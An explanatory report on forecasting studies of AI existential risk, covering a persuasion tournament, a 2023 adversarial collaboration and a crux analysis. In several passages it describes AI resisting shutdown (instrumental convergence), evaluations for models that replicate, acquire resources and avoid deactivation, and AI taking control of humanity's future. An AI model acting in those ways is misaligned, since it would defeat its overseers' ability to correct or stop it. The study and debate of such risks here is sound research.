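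The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, at 0.38% against 0.074%. For diseases, natural and engineered together, their figures were 1.8% for catastrophe and 0.012% for extinction. The disease figures come from a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that openly discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information. They therefore can't show whether debate works better on biological risk than on AI.

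According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The contrast nearly disappears when their extinction forecasts are compared as ratios. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the experts' forecast for extinction by 2100 was 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war, at 0.55%, and 7.9 times for AI. People who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high forecasts for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different general views of how fragile civilisation is, which an argument about what AI systems can do would not change.

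Both groups nevertheless gave AI high priority. The organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, and both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. They had said the same before the tournament, so this agreement isn't a success for dialogue. On a third question, about how to spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything, the superforecasters ranked AI first at the start but second, behind nuclear weapons, at the end. None of these questions compared extinction with present harms such as discrimination.

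### How little the forecasts moved

Avital Morris, writing with the institute about its plans, reports that on the questions with the widest initial disagreement, including extinction from AI, participants "disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament" as at the beginning. The organisers had expected argument to bring the two sides together. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) calls the convergence minimal and describes it as puzzling that people paid to persuade each other still disagreed so much.

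According to McCluskey, the superforecasters became more sceptical of AI risk during the persuasion stages, which moved them further from the experts. The gap between them and the AI experts still narrowed a little, so the AI experts must have lowered their estimates by more than the superforecasters did. The generalists who study existential risk showed no clear pattern, with some moving towards the average and others becoming more concerned.

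Forecasts converged much more on one AI question, the computing cost of the largest AI experiment. The experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' view. McCluskey kept his own forecast for 2030 at $12 billion. By the summer of 2023, with seven years left, he had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single Anthropic model. The experts were probably closer to the truth before the discussion, and convergence is a poor measure of success if the better-informed side gives way.

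Some participants did change their minds. An expert who commented on McCluskey's account remembered persuading "quite a few people" to raise their forecasts by offering considerations they hadn't thought of and clearing up misreadings of the questions. McCluskey's most surprising change was on a question unrelated to AI. He had put the chance of extinction from causes other than human activity at 0.01%, and raised it to 2% after someone suggested an alien invasion and the organisers confirmed that it would count.

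People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, although that top fifth was only five people. These scores don't establish who was right about the risk. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Early results don't settle the question either, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions that have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

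### What participants and readers criticised

McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. But he saw only a small fraction of the participants, and according to the original report, they included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. The organisers classified the experts by publications and work history, so they could check whether those with the strongest technical records forecast differently or changed their minds less. With 32 AI experts, they could detect only a large difference.

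Participants also complained that effort faded. The merged teams formed after months of work. One participant recalled that the organisers had required forum activity from the separate teams but not from the merged ones. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the argument was no longer fresh. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters.

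The Forecasting Research Institute tested part of this explanation and found that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. This is good evidence that low effort was not the only problem, but it may still have contributed, because active participants may have been writing to people who had stopped reading. The dropouts also make medians harder to compare over time, since a group's median can shift when members leave even if nobody changes their mind. Following only the people who finished would remove that problem, though they may have been unusually committed to their views.

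Another complaint was that there were too many questions. McCluskey wanted to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as when AI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong and how suddenly it would overtake people, but the discussion was spread over topics from climate to future births. The organisers kept more than five million words of argument, so they could check whether forecasts moved more on the questions that people discussed most. But contentious questions attract more comment, and people may also be harder to persuade on them.

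Many superforecasters had little prior exposure to the arguments about AI risk. McCluskey met several who regarded recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. He had more success with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causes. That person reconsidered after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for the mathematics of cause and effect. The organisers know how many hours each participant had spent on existential risk, so they could test whether newcomers changed their forecasts more than veterans did. But reciprocal scoring tested only whether people knew what others believed, not whether they could explain the reasons for those beliefs.

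It is unclear from the data how much the wording of the questions affected the answers. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but testing it would require randomly splitting one group between the two formats. Participants had also seen a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them 5%, which may have pulled the experts' answers towards that number.

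It is also unclear whether people would have changed their forecasts more in private. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the 2023 report with its later journal version, the organisers came to think they should perhaps have kept forecasts anonymous throughout, because public commitments are hard to abandon. One participant had the opposite complaint. He never felt a connection with anyone on his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and he thought teams of three to five would have worked better.

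### The missing comparison group

The tournament shows that a large disagreement about AI can remain almost unchanged after months of paid, written argument. It doesn't show how much the argument affected the outcome, because every participant was supposed to go through the same stages. Without the discussions, the two sides might have drifted further apart or ended in the same place. The tournament also can't separate the influence of teammates from that of the news.

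The sequence of stages only partly substitutes for a comparison group. Comparing forecasts before and after the teams merged gives a rough idea of how contact with the other side affected them, but by then people were tired and had spent weeks building a case with others like themselves. A cleaner design would randomly assign some participants to keep forecasting alone, some to argue only within their own group, and others to mixed teams from the start. Randomly varying the payments would show whether rewarding persuasion helps.

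The organisers turned to adversarial collaboration instead. In the plan Morris describes, the two sides agree in advance on near-term events that would change their minds. This addresses a weakness in the tournament's questions. Experts and superforecasters had agreed on many of the short-run forecasts but disagreed strongly about extinction, so the outcomes of those questions could not be used to tell who was right. The institute tried the new format in April and May 2023 with a much smaller group.

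## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides still disagreed because they had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI could cause extinction. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time among people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the Forecasting Research Institute's next study partly to test these explanations. It had fewer participants, a single subject and much closer supervision. By the end, each side could describe most of the other's main arguments, but the concerned group's median forecast of an AI catastrophe was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

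### How the study worked

The study ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, had all taken part in the tournament. The organisers expected the eleven concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, but three started at 10% or lower. The organisers looked for collaborative people in both groups, so the study tested dialogue between opponents who were unusually willing to cooperate.

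The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

To prepare, the sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The concerned group had no matching programme of sceptical reading or speakers.

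Most of the discussion took place on an online forum built for the project. Moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, mainly events by 2030 that would change their forecasts. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, or roughly three for each participant.

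This study paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, whereas the earlier tournament had offered prizes for accuracy and persuasion. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

### What moved the forecasts

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after | Raised forecast | Lowered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% | 5 | 4 |
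| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% | 0 | 6 |

One other sceptic's forecast rose only because of a typing error in the original. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap at the start or at the end. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell.

Rosenberg and colleagues list each person's forecasts and reasons, which show that little of this movement came from the sceptics' arguments. The same person held the concerned group's median forecast before and after the collaboration, and moved from 25% to 20%. If that person had not moved, the group's median would have stayed at 25%. They said they lowered their forecast because the response to AI risk in the previous couple of months had been more serious than they expected.

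Two others in the concerned group credited policy or public attention. One halved a 60% forecast, partly because a slowdown in AI research had come to seem more likely. The other went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which the original estimate had not included. The study may have prompted that thinking, so the effects of dialogue and outside events are hard to separate fully. Together, these three people accounted for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the six concerned participants cut their forecasts.

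The study ran in the spring of 2023, an unusual time for such work. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, governments were starting to respond, and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk appeared as the study was ending.

Discussion changed some forecasts. The most worried participant lowered their forecast of catastrophe from 65% to 55% after forum exchanges raised the possibility that AI might take control without immediately killing everyone, an outcome they now put at 10%. This brought their forecast closer to the sceptics', but they were no more confident that people would stay in control.

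One sceptic's first forecast was one in 100 million. On a call, the sceptic guessed there was a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. The sceptic later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The final forecast was one in a million, a hundred times the original, but the increase was only about 0.0001 percentage points. Another sceptic doubled their forecast simply because most people's were higher.

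The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its abstract, as posted on Philip Tetlock's Wharton School page, reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates, whereas in 2024 the authors had described "mild convergence". The firmer wording fits what participants said about their reasons, but it leaves out the fall in the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 20%. The abstract also covers two studies, while the 2024 report described one. It calls the two sides AI experts and expert forecasters, although in 2023 the concerned side included generalist researchers and two of the sceptics were domain experts.

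### Whether the sides understood each other

In a survey at the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared how each group described its own case with how the other group described it.

The two sides described several arguments in very similar terms. Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, which Yael, a concerned participant (all the names are aliases), summarised as "Extinction looks conjunctive". James, a sceptic, wrote that "Extinction or near-extinction is really hard", and Zoe, on the concerned side, described the sceptics' view as "Killing everyone is very hard".

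The sceptics' summaries of the concerned view also matched what the concerned participants said. Riley, who was concerned, called alignment "probably a hard technical problem", and Kim, a sceptic, gave the concerned view as "Alignment is unsolved/unsolvable". Blake, another sceptic, wrote a summary in the concerned group's own voice, including a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

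Each group's account of the other's case also had gaps. The concerned group's own list opened with the claim that survival would require many things to go right, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case omitted this point. The concerned group's account of the sceptics' case had no separate entry for the view that 2100 is too soon for AI to become so dangerous, although some members mentioned the delays in putting new technology to use.

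The test was fairly lenient. The organisers sorted the answers into themes and judged the match themselves. They did not ask participants whether the other side's summary of their case was fair, or have outside judges try to tell real statements from imitations. They also have no comparable survey from before the study, so they can't show that the dialogue improved anyone's understanding.

Participants' opinions of each other were mixed. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides thought the other side still misunderstood them or had the facts wrong.

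Rosenberg and colleagues found evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. They call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems right. The main complaint about the tournament was that the sceptics gave low forecasts because they had never taken in the basic case for AI risk. The survey makes this unlikely, but people can repeat an argument without understanding how it leads someone to a particular forecast.

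In a moderated call with Blake, a concerned participant named Wesley compared AI development to a car with a stuck accelerator and an increasingly powerful engine. The driver hasn't crashed yet, but steering keeps getting harder. Blake agreed that the car might well crash, but thought that forecasting extinction by 2100 meant predicting a crash on one very short stretch of road.

Wesley then asked whether Blake was doubtful because such powerful AI might not arrive this century or because it might arrive and turn out to be safe. Blake didn't rule out either. Blake also thought that existing safeguards seemed insufficient and didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how someone who believed all this could put the risk at one in a thousand.

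The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to outcomes nobody had thought of. Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked why people would survive in nearly all of those unforeseen outcomes: "Why does the complexity save you?" The hour was almost over, and the moderator ended the call still confused about where the two differed.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

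A participant suggested asking about more outcomes and longer periods. The resulting survey covered extinction caused by human misuse of AI, by an AI's own intent or by accident. It also covered a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level and a collapse in well-being, defined as people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

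| When at least one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The bottom row comes from a separate question about the chance that none of the outcomes would happen. Medians from different questions don't have to add up, and the sceptics' medians for the three periods total almost 40%. On either calculation, the two groups' estimates were far closer over a thousand years than over this century.

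The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours concluded in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is a fair reading, but the survey is not evidence that dialogue worked, because the organisers asked these questions only once. The groups may have agreed just as much before they met.

The two groups also had different disasters in mind. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was about 0.02%. Most of the risk that the sceptics saw before 2100 came from outcomes that people would survive. They gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people deliberately using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. Of the outcomes in the survey, this was the closest to the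 AI ethics camp's worry about concentrated power, though it is much more extreme than the harms that ethics researchers usually document.

The two groups still disagreed when the question covered mass death as well as extinction. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Their disagreement therefore went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places.

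According to the 2025 abstract, the differences shrank as the questions moved "from 2100 to 2500 and beyond", by which time both groups put the risk at 30–40%. This doesn't exactly match the 2023 survey, which asked about periods ending in 2100, 2200 and 3023, not 2500.

Much of the dispute concerned what would happen after AI became very capable. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

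The organisers called three sceptics to ask why they expected such a long delay, and analysed other sceptics' written reasons. Some sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks would take a long time to automate, as they had with self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and thought an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. People might also decide not to use the technology widely. The sceptics put a 20% chance on that by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

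### Theory against precedent

Wesley and Blake ran out of time while discussing what to assume by default. Teshi, a concerned participant, thought that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of going wrong. If extinction requires all four to go wrong, its probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.8%. If survival requires all four to go right, its probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, and the probability of extinction is 76%. Two people could agree about every step and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether one failure is enough to cause extinction. Real steps would also affect each other, which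 neither calculation allows for.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace these starting points to different views about evidence. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future usually fail. Blake's examples were the "population bomb", the panic over Halley's Comet and the Y2K bug. The concerned group put more weight on arguments with several logical steps, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. Gus, a sceptic, knew this argument but distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college.

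The concerned group also used precedents, pointing out that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. One member cut a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected. Part of the dispute was therefore about which precedent fits AI, and historical evidence can affect that choice.

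It's less clear that the groups have different worldviews in general. One commenter on the institute's online summary argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide, and that this takes theory. On this account, the concerned group's style of argument follows from its conclusion. Another commenter asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects or only on AI. Rosenberg and colleagues list that as a question for future research. Their evidence on worldviews consists mainly of quotations they chose from discussions about AI, so it can't settle whether the groups differ more generally.

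A third commenter was harsher on the concerned group, writing that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that the group's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too. This criticism would be more convincing if the superforecasters' record covered forecasts many decades ahead.

### Weaknesses of the design

With eleven people in each group, one person's change of mind could move a median, as it did on the concerned side. Like the tournament, the study had no control group. The organisers rely on participants' own explanations to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news, but people often don't know why they changed their minds.

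The sceptics did extra reading, met outside specialists and worked more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, yet their median forecast barely moved. That counts against the theory that they simply needed more exposure to the concerned case. The study was a weaker test of whether the concerned group needed more exposure to good sceptical arguments, because that group prepared less. A matching reading list chosen by the sceptics would have made the study fairer.

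Open Philanthropy paid for the study, suggested concerned participants, recommended reading for the sceptics and supplied one of the experts who answered their questions. A panel of its researchers would also have decided whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This doesn't show that the foundation influenced the forecasts, but safety researchers with weaker ties to it and to effective altruism might have argued differently or been easier to persuade.

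The moderators weren't always neutral either. In one forum thread, a moderator argued the concerned side at length to draw out Blake's reasoning. This helped clarify Blake's view, but it also gave the concerned side an extra advocate.

Because the organisers looked for strongly opposed forecasts, few participants started between the two sides. The closest were a sceptic who went from 3% to 2% and a concerned participant who went from 4% to 2.4%. More people in that range might have helped to explain each side to the other.

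The study recruited nobody to represent the AI ethics camp, and its result may not apply to that camp's dispute with safety researchers. Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes open inquiry in universities, advises that adversarial collaboration works best on factual claims that evidence could disprove. It is likely to be less effective when people disagree about values or about what counts as evidence. The 2023 participants disagreed about a factual claim that nobody can check for decades, and about what counted as evidence for it. Safety and ethics researchers also disagree about values, which could make agreement harder.

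## Which future events would bring the two groups closer

Eight weeks of argument barely changed the two groups' views in the 2023 study, but future events might. The organisers asked participants which events by 2030 would change their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They then calculated how much each event would inform each group and whether it would bring the groups closer, and found that no single event would come close to ending the disagreement.

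### How the study searched for cruxes

Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, many of them during forum discussions and video calls. Every two weeks the organisers chose about 11 of the most promising and turned them into forecasting questions, for a total of 33. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question.

Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. Two were whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI models, and whether AI would cause two disasters, the second larger than the first. The other two were whether the United States would adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies, and whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

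For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The organisers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 20%, the event at 35%, and catastrophe after the event at 28%. Cases with the event contribute 0.35 × 28, or 9.8, of the 20 percentage points. The other 10.2 points come from the 65% of cases without it, so the forecast without the event is 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%.

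This method saves time, but it relies on a number the participant never stated. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent. Asking participants for both conditional forecasts would have been a useful check, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod* software can handle both.

### How much an answer would tell one person

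Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own belief. Call the main question U (will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?) and the possible crux C. The formula is:

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U if not C), P(U)]

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q:

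KL[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The study's figures use base-10 logarithms, which give weight to ratios, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter even though it is only a tenth of a percentage point. If neither answer to a question would change the forecast, the value of information (VOI) is zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic named Eve put the probability of catastrophe at 3% and would have kept it there after a wave of deadly, AI-assisted cyberattacks.

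"Percent of maximum" is a crux's VOI as a percentage of the VOI of a perfect crux, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The maximum is about 0.244 for someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and 0.0034 for someone who gives it a 0.1% chance, because the second person has much less uncertainty to remove.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two people who each give a crux a 20% chance:

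| | Forecast now | If the event happens | If it does not | VOI | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 0.0127 | 5.2% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.0023 | 9.5% |

By the law of total probability, a person's forecast today must equal the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. Both sets of forecasts meet this condition: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0 for the concerned person, and 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0 for the sceptic.

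These examples match the typical participant's most informative question, which reached 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. Those figures are probably too high, because choosing each person's best result from more than thirty mostly hurried answers favours results that are high by chance.

### Why an informative event may not narrow the gap

Suppose the two people in the table are thinking about the same event. They are 24 points apart today. They will be 2.83 points apart if the event happens and 29.29 points apart if it does not. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is still 24 points.

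The same result holds for any event that both people consider equally likely. Each person's forecast today is the average of the forecasts they would make if the event did or didn't happen, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. When those weights match, the expected gap equals today's gap if the same person's forecast is higher in both cases, and is larger if their order reverses in one case. A gap in percentage points can therefore shrink in expectation only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is.

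Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a disagreement that a future event could resolve. Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) will arrive, while Bob gives it a 1% chance. Both would put the risk of doom at 60% if it arrived, so Alice's overall estimate of the risk today is about 60% and Bob's is about 1%. If it does arrive, they will agree on the risk, because they disagreed only about whether it would arrive.

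Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question is expected to change the distance between two people's beliefs:

VOD = D now − [r × D if C + (1 − r) × D if not C]

D is the two-way disagreement, KL[A, B] + KL[B, A], where A and B are the two people's forecasts of U. The weight r is a compromise between their probabilities for C. The organisers calculated r by converting both probabilities to odds, multiplying them, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. The two people should end up closer if VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative. Percent of maximum VOD is the share of the present disagreement that the answer should remove.

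Because D also accounts for ratios, it can give a different result from percentage points. In the earlier example, the expected gap stays at 24 points, but VOD is about −0.11, an increase in disagreement of roughly 30%. The concerned person's forecast is now 25 times the sceptic's, and it would be 72 times the sceptic's if the event did not happen, which is the more likely outcome.

Total probability also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later forecasting 1% or above. A 15% chance would contribute at least 0.15 percentage points to the average of their possible later forecasts, already more than 0.1%. Even a 10% chance is possible only if the forecast falls to zero in every other case. By the same calculation, a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 0.5% chance to reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

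This limit applies only to what the sceptic expects. Events can still surprise someone into a much larger change.

### The best shared crux

The most promising shared question was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. This question, or a quick version of it, was the best near-term crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

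For the median pair, Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (from the concerned group), the numbers were:

| | Catastrophe now | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe if found | Catastrophe if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would reduce the gap between the two groups from 22.7 to 21.48 points in expectation. They get that figure by applying the 5.35% reduction on the VOD scale to the gap in points. Weighting the two possible gaps by the compromise probability of 22.17% gives 21.67 instead, so the reduction is only about one point by either method.

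Even that point depends on whose estimate of the event is right. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's estimate of 31.5% but falls to about 20.9 with Blake's 15%, so almost all of the expected convergence comes from Blake's lower estimate. If evaluators did report these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points.

The other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. If evaluators found the abilities, their median forecast would rise tenfold to 1%, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%. The sceptics' own VOI figures might therefore greatly understate how much a sceptic would learn from this question. When the organisers recalculated the sceptics' median VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for the event, it rose about 120-fold.

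Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Xander, on the concerned side, would add 10 percentage points to his forecast because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Zoe would be a little less worried because evaluators would have caught the problem. James, a sceptic, noted that models might meet the criteria "only barely".

### What each group was waiting to see

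The table gives group medians for seven of the questions. A positive number in the last column means the answer should reduce disagreement in the median pair. The medians in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Percent of maximum VOI: concerned | Percent of maximum VOI: sceptics | Percent of maximum VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
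| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Major powers spend at least a year in a declared war | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |
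| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% | −1.64% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |

For each group, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would do so only for a good reason. They trusted the other side's reasoning less. Gus, a sceptic, said that if alignment researchers "don't convince me now", their later change of mind might not matter.

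The question of whether alignment researchers become much less worried would widen the gap more than any other in the study. Riley, a concerned participant with a forecast of 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic with a forecast close to zero, would not change it in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap between the two forecasts grew from 30 to about 33 percentage points.

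The groups' other leading cruxes also differed: alignment research and war mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technology and in AI systems that seek power on their own. If experts chosen by the concerned group accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, that group's median forecast would fall to 2%, but the median sceptic's forecast would not change. Resolving one group's cruxes would often have little effect on the other group's forecasts.

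Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. Some participants thought 4% growth was too close to past growth to be informative, and many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe. The question about 15% growth by 2070 reached 8.93% of the concerned group's maximum value of information (VOI), but such growth would make ten of the 22 participants more worried and eight less worried, while four would not change their forecasts. Some took rapid growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others expected it to bring more dangerous systems.

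AI solving a famous mathematical problem would also do little to settle the dispute. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and 23.75% if it did not. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

The exact rankings are not very reliable. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe following two escalating AI disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues also recalculated the rankings for many new groups of eleven, drawn at random from the same participants. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

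### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

It is too early to judge the leading cruxes, because their deadlines are in 2030 and two of them depend on what particular people will believe by then. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, but general progress doesn't settle the question about dangerous abilities. "Avoiding deactivation" could mean that copies of a model restart one another on rented computers, or that a model breaks into well-guarded data centres. Evaluators decide which standard applies, so the two groups could still disagree about a positive finding.

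Nobody appears to have published a tally of how the 2023 cruxes are turning out, and no participant appears to have reported changing a forecast of catastrophe because one of them was resolved. Without a follow-up survey, nobody can tell whether participants will react as they predicted. There is some reason to doubt that they will, because three concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the study for policy-related reasons, even though concerned participants generally expected policy cruxes to change their forecasts little.

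In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build small networks of linked questions about AI risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction from AI, four of the most informative indicators, and the risk of extinction depending on how each indicator turns out. The public record of these forecasts can show how a crowd's views change, but not whether the original sceptics and concerned participants are converging. Researchers could also use linked questions to ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together, which the 2023 study did not cover.

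### What a list for the safety and ethics camps would need

The safety and ethics camps could not simply reuse these questions, because every VOI and VOD score in the study concerns existential catastrophe. An ethics researcher who considers that risk negligible might give answers with almost no VOI, and the list would reveal nothing about their main concerns. Each camp should contribute at least one main question, and both should forecast the answers to all of them. One ethics question could be how many people will wrongly lose welfare payments through automated decisions by 2030.

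The list should also separate kinds of disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the debaters' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Organisers could settle definitions before asking for forecasts, and use future events to test factual and causal claims.

Future events cannot settle the moral premises, but organisers could ask participants how they would divide a research budget after each possible result. A person's current probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. Budgets don't have to follow this rule, so two people might expect their spending plans to converge even if they agree on how likely each result is. Agreeing on a budget would show that they agreed on policy, but not that their values or beliefs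 had moved closer.

The most useful factual questions would be ones where the camps expect different answers but agree on what each answer would mean. A good candidate is whether concern about extinction draws money away from work on present harms. Researchers could follow a fixed group of funders for two years and check whether those that increased spending on catastrophic risk cut spending on discrimination or labour rights. Before seeing the data, both camps would need to agree on which funders to include, what size of cut would count, and how to allow for other reasons for cuts.

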